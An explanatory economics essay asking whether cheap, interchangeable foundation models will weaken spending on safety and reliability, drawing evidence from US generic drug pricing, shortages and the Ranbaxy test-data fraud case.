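# Does Commoditization of Foundation Models Erode Investment in Safety and Reliability? Evidence from Generic Drugs

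## Why cheap, interchangeable products might be made less safely

Commoditization happens when buyers come to treat rival products as interchangeable and choose among them mainly on price. This usually benefits buyers, because competition pushes the price down towards the cost of production. But that cost includes testing, inspection and record-keeping, most of which buyers never see, and a seller with no margin left may try to save money on them. Economists have long asked whether sellers do this and what stops those who don't, and the question now has practical importance for artificial intelligence.

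A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, on which companies build many products. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a near-synonym, "general-purpose AI", for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Training produces a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds to a user's input. Some developers keep the weights secret and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Few customers own the computers that a large model needs, so many buy from a host (also called an inference provider), a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it. When several hosts offer the same open-weight model, price is the most visible difference between them.

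Developers and hosts also pay for work that does not show in a demonstration. Developers test models before release and build safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests or resist being hijacked. Hosts have to check that their copy of a model behaves as the original did. The law requires fairly little of this. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, but Bengio and colleagues found that most such risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to write parts of it into law. Companies can stop spending on whatever the law does not require.

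Generic drugs offer a much longer record of the same kind of market. A generic drug is a copy of an off-patent medicine that a regulator has approved as equivalent to the original and that pharmacists can substitute for it. The US approval route dates from the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984. *The Generic Drug Trilemma* (Hemel and Ouellette, 2022) explains that the inventor of a drug must run clinical trials, at an average cost of $114 million by one estimate, while the maker of a copy can rely on those trials and need only show bioequivalence. This means that the amount of active ingredient reaching the place where it acts, and the speed at which it gets there, do not differ significantly from the original's. As of September 2019, 19 states required pharmacists to substitute a cheaper generic for a prescribed brand-name drug unless the doctor had forbidden it, and the other 31 allowed them to.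 More than 90 per cent of US prescriptions are now for off-patent drugs.

Legislators deliberately made generic drugs interchangeable, and prices fell as intended. Hemel and Ouellette argue that policy can fairly easily achieve any two of low prices, sufficient supply and high quality, but that achieving all three is hard.

Approval covers a drug's recipe. After that, good manufacturing practice (GMP, or CGMP in US texts) protects the quality of each batch through legally required controls, tests and records. Following it costs money every working day. It also depends on data integrity, meaning that the test and production records are complete, true and unaltered, because an inspector who arrives months later has little other evidence.

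### Quality that buyers cannot see

Economists sort goods by when a buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) classes clothes as search goods, which buyers judge by inspecting them before paying, and wine as an experience good, which buyers judge by drinking it. Buyers of credence goods remain unsure of the quality even after use. They may not know what they needed, as with a car repair, or they may know what they needed but not what the seller supplied, as with organic food or low-emission electricity.

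Medicines, like organic food, are largely credence goods. A patient whose blood pressure stays high cannot know whether the tablet contained too little of the drug or the full dose didn't work. AI models are more mixed. A programmer sees at once when generated code won't run, so in that respect the model is an experience good. But the programmer can't easily tell whether a host has quietly substituted a cheaper, slightly worse version of the model, or how the model would respond to an attack nobody has tried on it yet.

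A market can collapse when buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this can happen, using the example of used cars (a "lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at the same price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so buyers value them at 0.75 on average and will not pay 1. If the price falls, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average quality falls again. Whatever the price, the cars on offer are worth only three quarters of it to buyers, so no cars are sold.

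Akerlof extended the point to fraud. People who pass off bad goods as good ones cheat their customers and also drive honest sellers out of business, and the second loss may well be larger. He listed guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences among the institutions that limit this harm. Brand names work because a disappointed customer can stop buying the brand. Generic substitution weakens that protection because the pharmacy picks the manufacturer and the patient may never notice the name.

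### The price at which honesty pays

A manufacturer can choose the quality of each batch, unlike the sellers in Akerlof's example, whose cars are already good or bad. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would make a manufacturer keep its promises if no court could enforce them and its managers did not value honesty for its own sake. The only remaining deterrent is the threat of losing future customers, which has no force if those customers bring in no profit. They concluded that firms will always cheat when the price equals the cost of making a good product.

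A little algebra shows how much above cost the price has to be. Let good quality cost H per unit to make and poor quality cost L. The seller charges P and sells one unit each period. An honest seller earns P − H in every period, indefinitely. A cheating seller earns the larger amount P − L, but at the end of each period there is a chance d that buyers find out, and after that nobody buys from this seller again. With an interest rate of r per period, the honest stream of profits is worth (P − H)(1 + r)/r today and the cheating stream is worth (P − L)(1 + r)/(r + d). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

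P ≥ H + (r/d)(H − L).

The quality-assuring price is the lowest price that satisfies this condition, where d is the detection probability. Klein and Leffler assumed that all buyers learn of any cheating by the next period, so d equals 1. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, allowed for the chance that buyers fail to observe true quality and derived the same expression from a slightly different set-up. He gave safety features as his example of an attribute that is difficult to detect even after purchase.

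Suppose a good unit costs 1.00 to make, a poor one costs 0.80, and interest is 10 per cent a period. If buyers always discover cheating after one period, the price has to be 1.02 to keep sellers honest, a premium of only 2 per cent over cost. If the product and its costs stay the same but the chance of discovery is 5 per cent a period, a cheating seller can expect to last about twenty periods, and the price has to be 1.40.

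Klein and Leffler described the premium as "protection money" that consumers pay for good behaviour. They thought this could plausibly apply to drugs, since a patient cannot make up for poor tablets by taking more of them. In their account, sensible buyers refuse any offer below the quality-assuring price because they infer that a seller charging so little will cheat. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality When Buyers Do Not Know the Sellers' Cost?*, objected that this argument relies on customers knowing what good quality costs to produce. A purchaser who receives bids of 1.00 and 1.40 for officially equivalent goods may think the lower bidder is efficient and the higher one greedy.

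Customers must also know whose product they have used. If they don't, Klein and Leffler noted, one bad product reduces trust in every firm in the industry, so each firm has less reason to take care. And the firm must expect to stay in the market, because a firm that plans to leave next year has no later sales to protect, whatever premium it earns today.

A firm with a low profit margin can still have something to lose, though. In the theory, its stake depends on the gap between the price and the costs it could recover by closing down. A company that has sunk money into a specialised factory or a brand loses that investment if customers leave, even if its accounts show only an ordinary return. By this reasoning, a drug maker with a purpose-built sterile plant has more at stake than its margin suggests, while a company hosting an AI model has less at stake because its general-purpose computers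 could quickly be switched to another model.

### Fines, and firms that cannot pay them

A regulator or court can add a penalty to the loss of custom. Let F be a fine for each unit sold in the period when the cheating comes to light. A seller with no margin at all, for whom P equals H, earns nothing by honesty and saves H − L by cheating, but pays F with probability d. Honesty then requires

F ≥ (H − L)/d.

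With the same costs and a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the fine F must be at least 4.00, four times the selling price. A smaller fine can be combined with a margin. For example, a fine of 2.00 lowers the quality-assuring price from 1.40 to 1.20.

| Chance of discovery per period | Lowest price that keeps a seller honest, with no fine | Lowest fine per unit that keeps a seller honest, with no margin |
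|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 4.00 |
| 1% | 3.00 | 20.00 |

Large fines are a weaker deterrent when a firm cannot pay them in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses firms and people who cannot pay for the harm they cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all that anyone can collect. Under strict liability, where whoever causes an accident pays regardless of how careful they were, Shavell showed that those with very few assets take no care, and that above that level care rises with wealth.

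Thin margins make this worse because a firm that earns little accumulates little. Suppose a company sells a million units a period at cost and faces the fine of 4.00 per unit, or 4 million in total. If it owns only 1 million, the real fine is 1.00 per unit, which is enough to deter it only if the chance of discovery is at least 20 per cent. Raising the official fine to 10.00 or 100.00 would not help, because the company cannot pay more than it owns.

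Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, which lets a firm escape liability if it took proper care. This gives firms a stronger incentive to be careful, so some whose assets fall short of the possible loss will still behave well. Compulsory insurance can also help if the insurer can check what the firm is doing and charge accordingly. If the insurer can't, the policy weakens the incentive to be careful. Shavell (2005) added in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* that requiring firms to hold a minimum of assets may shut out some small ones that ought to be in business. This makes the requirement a difficult tradeoff in any market where low prices depend on easy entry.

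### What can hold quality up

Four quantities in the algebra can be changed: the seller's margin, the chance of detection, the penalty, and the extra cost of doing the job properly. Some are more worthwhile to change than others. Doubling detection from 5 to 10 per cent halves both the premium and the fine needed to keep sellers honest. A higher price achieves little where detection is very rare, as the last row of the table shows, and where detection is impossible, a rich monopolist gains by cheating just as a struggling generic manufacturer does. Higher prices might restore quality, as manufacturers argue, but only if someone is checking for cheating.

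Making quality cheaper to produce is the least discussed of the four and in some ways the most attractive. If better equipment cuts the cost of a good unit from 1.00 to 0.90 while a poor one still costs 0.80, the saving from making the poor one halves. At 5 per cent detection, the quality-assuring price drops from 1.40 to 1.10, which also benefits buyers. Regulators can also narrow the cost gap with a minimum standard, which raises L by forbidding the worst and cheapest version. Shapiro showed that such a standard reduces the premium on everything above it but hurts buyers who would have been content with the forbidden grade. The standard must also be enforced, which again depends on detection.

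### When competition raises quality

Competition does not always reduce quality. In Klein and Leffler's model, if buyers can judge quality for free, competing firms sell each grade at the lowest cost of making it, and buyers don't have to pay a premium to deter firms from cutting quality. Competition may also help when buyers discover quality shortly after purchase, because they can then switch to another supplier.

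Laboratory experiments support both halves of this. Dulleck and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment on experience goods by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which letting sellers build a reputation improved the outcome and adding competition improved it further. In their own experiment, Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people trade a credence good. Each buyer had a problem that needed either a high-quality or a low-quality remedy, but only the seller knew which, and the seller chose what to supply. The researchers tested all sixteen combinations of having or not having competition, reputation, liability for inadequate goods and proof of what the seller had supplied. Competition lowered prices and led to the most trade, but it did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable, because without liability they often supplied an inadequate remedy. Reputation made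 little difference. Buyers in this experiment could see afterwards whether their problem was solved, which a patient with a weak tablet often can't.

Evidence from real industries is less clear-cut. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, a study summarised on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky blog, found that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved went on to do worse in their product markets, but the effect was significant only where they had competitors to lose business to. The threat of losing business this way depends on someone discovering the misconduct.

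Evidence from airlines gives some support to the worry that lower profits make products less safe. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) compared the operating margins of 35 large US carriers from 1957 to 1986 with their accident rates a year later. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The basic estimate is fairly imprecise, but the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, which makes it hard to attribute the result to some airlines having better managers. The effect was strongest among the smaller carriers in the sample. Rose found no clear effect on accidents for the larger ones, and suggested that federal inspectors might hold them to a tighter standard or that they might find it easier to raise money.

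Two findings are reasons for caution about a simple link between low profit and low safety. The US government freed airlines to compete on fares and routes in 1978, which is about as close to sudden commoditization as the industry has come. Rose's data show no rise in accident risk afterwards, although federal safety regulation stayed in place throughout. The management researcher Peter Madsen later studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to Brigham Young University, where he worked, airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. If so, the risk may be greatest when managers are close to a financial target and a small saving would get them there.

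### Harm to buyers and harm to everyone else

In the economic models behind the lemons problem and the quality-assuring price, the person who pays for a bad product is also the person it harms. That is true of reliability, which is whether a product consistently does what its buyer paid for. If a foundation model garbles a customer's invoices, the customer bears most of the harm, and so has a reason to pay more for reliability and to punish a seller who lets it slip. Safety is whether a product avoids serious harm, including harm to people who neither bought nor used it. For example, when a foundation model helps a customer break into a stranger's computer, the stranger is harmed but the customer gets what they wanted.

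Competition can make safety checks more lenient when customers want leniency and other people bear the harm. In vehicle emissions testing, motorists want to pass, but other people breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities that motorists chose themselves. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. They were competing by offering illegal leniency, which customers saw as quality. Bennett and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where sellers could not compete freely on price, so it may be weaker in a market where sellers compete mainly on price.

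The price condition works through lost sales, but buyers who don't mind harm to outsiders will keep buying after they learn of it. No profit margin, however large, then makes care the more profitable choice. Penalties and making care cheaper still work, and a few buyers may have their own reasons to insist on care. Where customers prefer the laxer product, as motorists do, a seller who cheats gains more than the saving H − L, because it also wins business. Safeguards on AI models can fall into this category, since a model that refuses dangerous requests will sometimes refuse a harmless one and annoy a paying customer.

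Under this distinction, drug quality is mostly a matter of reliability, because a bad tablet usually harms the patient who takes it, although an underdosed antibiotic can also help breed resistant bacteria. If drug quality suffers even though users have every reason to care about it, AI safeguards would probably suffer more, because they often protect people who are not customers.

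## How generic drug prices fell in the United States, and what followed

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 made it cheap to start selling a copy of an off-patent drug. The copier can rely on the inventor's clinical trials, so its abbreviated application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only has to show that the copy is bioequivalent to the original and that the factory can make it consistently. According to Hemel and Ouellette, this process usually costs $1 million to $5 million and takes one to three years. The shortcut works because most older medicines are molecules small enough, at 20 to 100 atoms, for a laboratory to measure whether two samples are chemically the same.

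In exchange, companies that develop new drugs can recover up to five years of patent life lost to testing and review. For a new active ingredient, they also get five years in which no generic manufacturer may rely on their trial data. The first generic manufacturer to challenge a patent in its application can sell its drug for 180 days before the FDA approves a second generic, which rewards companies for challenging doubtful patents.

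Of 206 small-molecule drugs that the FDA approved as tablets or capsules between 1995 and 2010, 167 had at least one approved generic by the end of 2021. Prices fall as more companies make a generic. Conrad and Lutter (2019), cited by Hemel and Ouellette, estimate that the median generic costs 61 per cent of the original brand price when one company makes it and 21 per cent when four do.

Americans gained a great deal from the fall in prices. Researchers at the RAND Corporation found that in 2018 unbranded generics cost 16 per cent less in the United States than in other rich countries, and made up 84 per cent of the volume of drugs sold, against 35 per cent elsewhere. (If copies sold under brand names are included, US buyers pay 21 per cent more than their peers.) Low prices also matter medically, because some people don't take their medicines as prescribed when they cost too much. In one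 survey, three in ten US adults said this had happened to them in the past year. A fall in price can therefore improve health by itself, and the harm from poor quality has to be weighed against that gain.

### Why buyers choose the cheapest version

Pharmacists can replace one company's generic with another's, and insurers' payment rules give them a strong reason to pick the cheapest. Hernandez's testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, *Drug Shortages* (2023), explains how this works under Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

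An insurer's agent generally pays the pharmacy a fixed amount for a generic drug, whichever company made it. Suppose the payment is $5.00 for a month's supply. A careful manufacturer charges the pharmacy $3.00 and a rival charges $2.80. The pharmacy earns $2.00 on the first and $2.20 on the second, so it buys the second. It earns the extra 20 cents even if the cheaper tablets are slightly weak. The careful manufacturer can win the order back only by cutting its price.

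Hospitals face the same incentive. Medicare pays a hospital one sum for a patient's whole stay, based on the diagnosis, and the hospital buys the drugs out of that sum, so it keeps whatever it saves on a vial. When Medicare pays separately for a drug given in a clinic, it pays 106 per cent of the average sales price across all versions. If the average is $10.00, the clinic receives $10.60 whether it paid $9.00 or $11.00, so it gains by buying the cheaper version. For patented drugs with a single maker, the same rule gives the clinic a reason to choose a more expensive drug, because the extra 6 per cent is then a larger sum.

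These rules also make it hard for manufacturers to raise prices after they have fallen. Medicare's payment takes two quarters to reflect a change in the average price, so a clinic that stays with a manufacturer after a price rise loses money in the meantime. Since 2017, Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, has also charged generic manufacturers a penalty when their prices rise faster than inflation. A company that improves its factory may therefore be unable to recover the cost from customers.

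The buyers are also very large. According to the economist Wosińska (2025), four buying groups account for more than 90 per cent of the generic volume that pharmacies purchase. Each group combines one or more big pharmacy businesses with other partners, usually a wholesaler. Three group purchasing organisations, which negotiate for hospitals, cover over 80 per cent of hospital beds. A manufacturer that loses one of these customers can lose a large part of its sales at once.

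Buyers of this size could afford to investigate their suppliers, but they have little reason to. A purchasing organisation earns its fee only when hospitals use its contracts, and hospitals want the lowest price.

### How far prices fell

Wosińska cites industry analyses in which the prices of most generics fell by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2017 and 2018, and by 5 to 10 per cent a year by 2021. At 10 per cent a year, a price falls by about two fifths in five years. A 2024 analysis found that prices of tablets and capsules fell by as much as 25 per cent in one year, although a change in the government's price survey probably exaggerated the drop. Many of the best-selling generics now cost a pharmacy less than $1.50 for a 30-day supply. Of the 20 injectable generics that hospitals use most, eight were listed at less than $1 and only four at $5 or more.

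The FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019), a federal task force's report on why medicines run out, cites an estimate that the consumer price index for generics sold in pharmacies fell by about 80 per cent between 2007 and 2016. The price of capecitabine, a cancer drug, fell from about $28 a pill before generics arrived to under $2 by 2023.

Not all generic prices fell. Hemel and Ouellette report that between 2010 and 2015, 315 of 1,441 established generics, more than a fifth, suddenly at least doubled in price. Sudden rises are easier when a drug has only one or two manufacturers, which is common, since the median number of manufacturers in a generic market is two or three. Only part of the generic trade is fully commoditized, with many rivals and prices close to cost.

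### From low prices to weaker quality control

Wosińska describes how these prices affect manufacturing, beginning with unstable orders. Long-term contracts often require a manufacturer to match any lower price that a competitor offers, sometimes weekly, but don't specify how much it will sell at that price. Because raw materials and production slots take months to arrange, the manufacturer has to guess whether to make a large batch, which costs less per tablet but may go unsold, or a small batch, which costs more per tablet.

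A production line for a branded drug may make the same product for several years, while a generic line may switch among 20 to 30 products in one year. Once competitors have arrived, a single run may last only three to ten days. Each changeover requires labour, idle machine time, validation and paperwork, and a careless one can leave traces of one drug in the next. Frequent changeovers worsen the incentive problem because they add quality work for each tablet sold. A company therefore saves more by skipping that work, and thin margins already leave it with less profit to lose if it is caught.

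Manufacturers then save money on quality control. Wosińska's *When cheap becomes fragile* (Brookings Institution, 2026), adapted from her testimony, describes how. They may cut staff in the quality unit, the department responsible for quality assurance, and make it less independent. They may also blend its work with production and carry out fewer audits and investigations.

The last step is the decision to release a batch. Test results can be ambiguous, and companies often have to use judgement in deciding whether to withhold or recall a questionable batch. A company that earns 5 cents on every dollar of cost needs the profit from twenty good batches to pay for one it throws away. The maker of a patented drug may cover the same loss with a single good batch, and has far more future profit at risk if a bad one reaches patients. Wosińska adds that the FDA tends to be flexible with a manufacturer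 that breaks the rules when patients depend on its product, which further weakens the deterrent.

This is largely an expert's account of incentives. Wosińska declares no financial stake. FDA warning letters record weak quality units and poor review of batch records, especially at overseas and generic plants, but they don't establish that low prices caused these failures.

FDA economists came closer to testing the link between falling prices and shortages. For the 2019 report, they compared 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 with drugs of similar age, price, sales volume and form that did not. For 86 of the 163, revenue fell by 12.9 per cent a year before the shortage, compared with 3.3 per cent for the comparison group. Prices of the 86 fell by 2.5 per cent a year, while those of the comparison drugs rose by 2.9 per cent. The other 77 showed no such pattern, so falling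 prices can explain at most about half of the shortages. Even among the 86, early production problems may sometimes have caused the fall in sales.

A change in Medicare's payment rules provides somewhat better evidence. The FDA report describes a 2017 study by Yurukoglu, Liebman and Ridley, which examined sterile injectables after Medicare changed how much it paid for drugs given in clinics. Shortages rose more for drugs with a larger share of Medicare patients, and for those whose payments and manufacturers' prices had fallen further. Another cause could explain this result only if it also most affected the drugs most exposed to Medicare.

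### What shortages can and cannot measure

Researchers study shortages partly because the FDA keeps a list of them, while no comparable count exists of bad batches that reached patients. Many shortages result from manufacturing quality problems. Wosińska reports that these problems caused 56 per cent of shortages in 2011, 62 per cent between 2013 and 2017, and 46 per cent in 2022. For 2013 to 2017, the FDA attributed another 12 per cent to unexpected demand, 5 per cent to natural disasters and 3 per cent to companies discontinuing a product. It did not know the cause of the remaining 18 per cent.

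Cheap drugs are also in shortage more often. The IQVIA Institute's *Drug Shortages in the U.S. 2023* (2023) drew on a health-data company's sales records and sorted 2,026 drugs by their list price in the first half of 2023.

| List price per unit | Drugs on the market | Drugs in shortage | Share in shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 | 631 | 70 | 11.1% |
| $1 to $4.99 | 315 | 24 | 7.6% |
| $5 to $9.99 | 153 | 6 | 3.9% |
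| $10 to $99.99 | 426 | 17 | 4.0% |
| $100 to $499.99 | 263 | 5 | 1.9% |
| $500 and over | 238 | 3 | 1.3% |

The generic manufacturers' trade association, which has an interest in higher prices, funded this study. The pattern is fairly clear, but the comparison is rough. A unit is one pill or, for many injections, one millilitre, so a full injected dose can cost several times the listed figure. The bands also mix old generics with new patented drugs, which differ in many ways besides price.

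A shortage is only an indirect sign of poor quality, because a faulty batch that nobody notices doesn't cause one. Shortages often begin when someone finds a problem. The cancer drug cisplatin, for example, ran short in 2023 after FDA inspectors found deficiencies at a company that supplied about half the market. An increase in shortages can therefore mean that factories have become worse or that inspectors have become better at finding problems.

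Shortages can be a misleading measure of quality. Wosińska thinks tablets may face even stronger price pressure than injectables, yet they run short less often. Tablets are simpler to make, more companies make them, and a factory can switch a line from one tablet to another fairly quickly, while an injectable may need a sterile line that can make nothing else. These advantages help keep tablets in supply, but a steady supply is little evidence that each tablet contains what it should.

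Shortages can also happen when a drug is profitable and has no quality problems. The new diabetes and obesity drugs known as GLP-1 agonists were still under patent when demand more than doubled and supplies ran out.

The trend over time is another reason for caution. According to BioPharm International's *Drug Shortage Reports Emphasize Continuing Problems*, the FDA counted 251 new shortages in 2011 and only 55 in 2023, even though generic prices kept falling for much of that period. The agency also worked with manufacturers to prevent 236 shortages in 2023. It sometimes prevents shortages by relaxing its rules, so the count could be low partly because the agency tolerates problems that would once have stopped production. The shortages that do occur are often long. The IQVIA Institute found that 58 per cent of those active in June 2023 had lasted more than two years.

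### Why brand manufacturers keep spare capacity

Shortages of the drugs in the FDA's sample rarely led to the higher prices that attract more supply in most markets. Only 18 per cent of the drugs had a price rise of at least 50 per cent that lasted six months, and only 30 per cent had returned to their earlier sales volume after a year, or by the end of the shortage if that came sooner. Approval was seldom the obstacle, since an average of three companies per drug already had permission to sell it and had chosen not to.

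Spare capacity would prevent many of these shortages, but it costs money whether or not anyone uses it. A patented drug and a generic might each cost $1.00 a dose to make, with the patented drug selling at $20.00 and the generic at $1.05. If production stops and a million doses go unsold, the patented drug's maker loses $19 million in profit and the generic's maker loses $50,000. A reserve production line might cost the same for both, but only the patented drug's maker has a good reason to pay for it. For the same reason, that company will spend more on quality systems that stop the main line from failing. Only 12 of the 132 drugs in shortage in June 2023 were brand-name drugs.

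Contracts could give generic manufacturers a reason to supply drugs reliably by making them pay for failing to deliver. Many contracts include such a clause, which usually requires the manufacturer to cover the buyer's extra cost of buying the drug elsewhere. The FDA task force found these clauses generally weak. They may expire after a short time, and they are of little use when no other company has the drug to sell.

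### Price, quantity and quality

Hemel and Ouellette's trilemma treats shortages and poor quality as alternative results of the same pressure. Their examples show how a government that pursues two of three goals, low prices, ample supply and high quality, loses ground on the third. In 1993 Congress capped the price that a federal programme would pay for existing childhood vaccines, allowing increases only for inflation, and left quality standards unchanged. By 2004 eight of the eleven routine vaccines had gone into shortage, and cheaper vaccines were more likely to run short. Chile tightened quality standards by requiring manufacturers to prove that their generics were bioequivalent. The number of drugs on the market fell by 25 per cent and average prices rose by 10 per cent. A government that wants drugs to be both cheap and plentiful can make approval easier, at some risk to safety.

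Some reforms advance one goal much more than they set back another, and Hemel and Ouellette think better manufacturing technology might advance all three.

In the US generic market, payment rules hold prices down and the law sets a high standard of quality. Whether supply or quality suffers then depends heavily on enforcement. If inspectors find a fault and production stops, patients may go without the drug. If inspectors miss or tolerate the fault, the drug stays on sale and patients take it without knowing the risk. Wosińska expects tariffs on imported generics to have the same effect. Manufacturers that could not pass on the cost would spend less on maintenance and quality control. Output would fall if the FDA caught the resulting problems, and quality would fall if its oversight weakened.

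David Gaugh, then interim head of the generic manufacturers' trade association, argued in Axios' *Low prices are contributing to America's drug shortage problem* that most generic shortages cannot be solved without higher prices. He may well be right that somebody has to pay more, but a general price rise would be hard to sustain while pharmacies and hospitals still profit by switching to whichever manufacturer cuts its price first. The extra money would have to go specifically to suppliers that had proved reliable.

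## Ranbaxy: fabricated test data at a large generic manufacturer

A manufacturer under price pressure can test its drugs less carefully and accept a greater risk of bad batches. It can also skip tests and invent the results, which saves more money and is harder to notice. Ranbaxy Laboratories, then India's largest drug maker and the first foreign generic manufacturer to sell in the United States, did this for years. In May 2013 its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, which included selling adulterated drugs and lying to the FDA about test dates. (In US law a drug is adulterated if its maker broke GMP rules, even if the tablets turn out to be sound.)

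The plea covered only a few drugs. *Dirty medicine*, by the journalist Eban (2013), reconstructs much of the rest from more than 1,000 confidential company documents and from interviews with current and former employees. Ranbaxy declined to give interviews, and some of the people involved dispute their former colleagues' accounts.

### What the company's own investigation found

In 2004 the World Health Organization inspected Vimta Laboratories, a contractor that ran clinical tests of Ranbaxy's HIV drugs. Results that should have differed from patient to patient were identical. (Vimta says it carried out its studies as required.) Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's new head of research, then heard from a colleague that the problem went well beyond Vimta. In August he asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who managed the company's research information, to check every product in every market.

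Thakur's staff compared Ranbaxy's manufacturing data with what the company had told regulators. After ten days they had enough evidence for a confidential report to the chief executive. Later that year Kumar told a committee of the board that some of the data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries was fabricated. The table shows Eban's findings from the internal reports and, for the United States, from former employees' accounts.

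| Market or product | What Ranbaxy had done |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Fully and accurately tested only 8 of the 163 products approved since 2000 |
| Kenya, Ethiopia, Uganda, Egypt, Myanmar, Thailand, Vietnam, Peru, Dominican Republic | Run no tests and invented all the data |
| Europe | Used ingredients from unapproved sources, invented shelf-life data, and tested different formulations from the ones it sold |
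| HIV drugs | Blended ingredients that had failed purity tests with better ones until the mixture passed |
| United States | Presented small research batches as much larger ones, and tested brand-name drugs in place of its own |

Kumar proposed withdrawing every affected drug, repeating the suspect tests and telling regulators. He did not get the authority and resigned within two days. Ranbaxy withdrew the seven Vimta-tested HIV drugs from the WHO's approved list and disclosed nothing else. Thakur left in April 2005, after the company accused him of looking at pornography at work. He says someone had tampered with the computer records.

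### How false tests hide a bad drug

Drugs change with time, heat and damp. In a stability test, the manufacturer keeps samples in a chamber at a set temperature and humidity, removes some at fixed intervals, such as 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and measures their strength and impurities. The results determine the expiry date and storage instructions. Accelerated tests use harsher conditions to reveal potential problems sooner.

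Suppose a tablet loses 1 per cent of its strength each month and is unacceptable below 90 per cent. After 12 months in the chamber, it would measure 88 per cent, so the company could not claim a shelf life of a year. But a sample that spent three months in the chamber and nine in a refrigerator might still measure about 97 per cent. If the laboratory records this as a 12-month result, the tablet appears to last much longer than it will in a patient's home.

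Ranbaxy's records made this kind of error possible. In February 2006, FDA inspectors at its Paonta Sahib plant found hundreds of stability samples in refrigerators, with no log of what they were or how long they had been there. The FDA (2009) later told Ranbaxy that the company had run many tests weeks or months after the reported dates, and in some cases had tested the supposed 3-, 6- and 9-month samples on the same day or within a few days of each other.

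Ranbaxy checked 171 stability reports on refrigerated samples and found false test dates in all of them and 122 wrong results. It also concluded that every sample had met its specifications, which is some reassurance about the tablets, but that conclusion came from the company under investigation. In at least one pending application, a sample reported as passing had exceeded the limit for an impurity. Even after correcting the dates for two drugs, Ranbaxy kept sending the false ones to the FDA.

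In a bioequivalence test, volunteers usually take the generic and the brand-name drug on separate occasions, and a laboratory measures the amount of the drug in their blood over the following hours. The FDA looks mainly at the peak concentration and the total exposure. A company that secretly gives volunteers the brand-name drug both times is comparing that drug with itself, so it will almost certainly pass without learning anything about its own tablets.

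Kathy Spreen, a doctor who joined Ranbaxy's US office in 2004, became suspicious because the blood concentration curves for two of the company's drugs exactly matched those of the brand-name versions. Even two batches from the same factory normally differ slightly. Spreen repeatedly asked for the underlying data but never received them.

A recipe that works in a small mixer may not work in a large one, so the FDA wants evidence from large trial batches, known as exhibit batches. According to Eban's sources, Ranbaxy sometimes tested small research batches instead and described them as exhibit batches. It then went straight to commercial production, so nobody had properly tested the product that patients bought.

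### Why reviewers working from documents missed it

An FDA reviewer receives tables and reports, while the samples and laboratory notebooks stay at the factory. The reviewer can check whether the figures support the proposed expiry date, but not whether they came from actual tests. Gary Buehler, who ran the agency's generic drug office for ten years, told Eban that the system "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant".

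FDA inspectors found nothing wrong at Paonta Sahib in December 2004. Fourteen months later, with information from Thakur, they found the refrigerators and learned that staff routinely discarded raw data. Knowing where to look seems to have mattered a great deal, since they found these problems even though the agency had given the company almost three months' notice of the second visit.

Testing the drugs themselves also revealed little. FDA officials told reporters in 2008 that many products from the company's Paonta Sahib and Dewas plants had met their specifications when the agency tested them in 2006. Eban reports an exception, the acne drug Sotret, which broke down long before its expiry date. Passing these tests does not rule out fraud, because a fresh tablet can contain the right dose even if the data on its shelf life are false. Testing a sample also provides little evidence about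 the quality of untested batches.

The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Drugs Manufactured at the Dewas and Paonta Sahib Facilities* reported no evidence of harm to patients. Patients can seldom recognise a weak tablet, so this is only modest evidence that the drugs were safe.

### From the first letter to the guilty plea

Thakur first wrote to regulators in August 2005, under a false name and without a lawyer. The FDA took the information seriously but acted slowly. Ten days after its first conference call with Thakur, it announced the approval of a Ranbaxy HIV drug for children. In June 2006 it stopped considering new applications from the Paonta Sahib plant but left its existing drugs on sale. Criminal investigators searched the company's US headquarters in February 2007.

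That April, Thakur sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens bring a case on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The law applied because government health programmes had paid for the drugs, and prosecutors argued that the programmes should not have paid for drugs made in breach of GMP. Thakur received $48.6 million, about 21 per cent of the federal share of the civil settlement.

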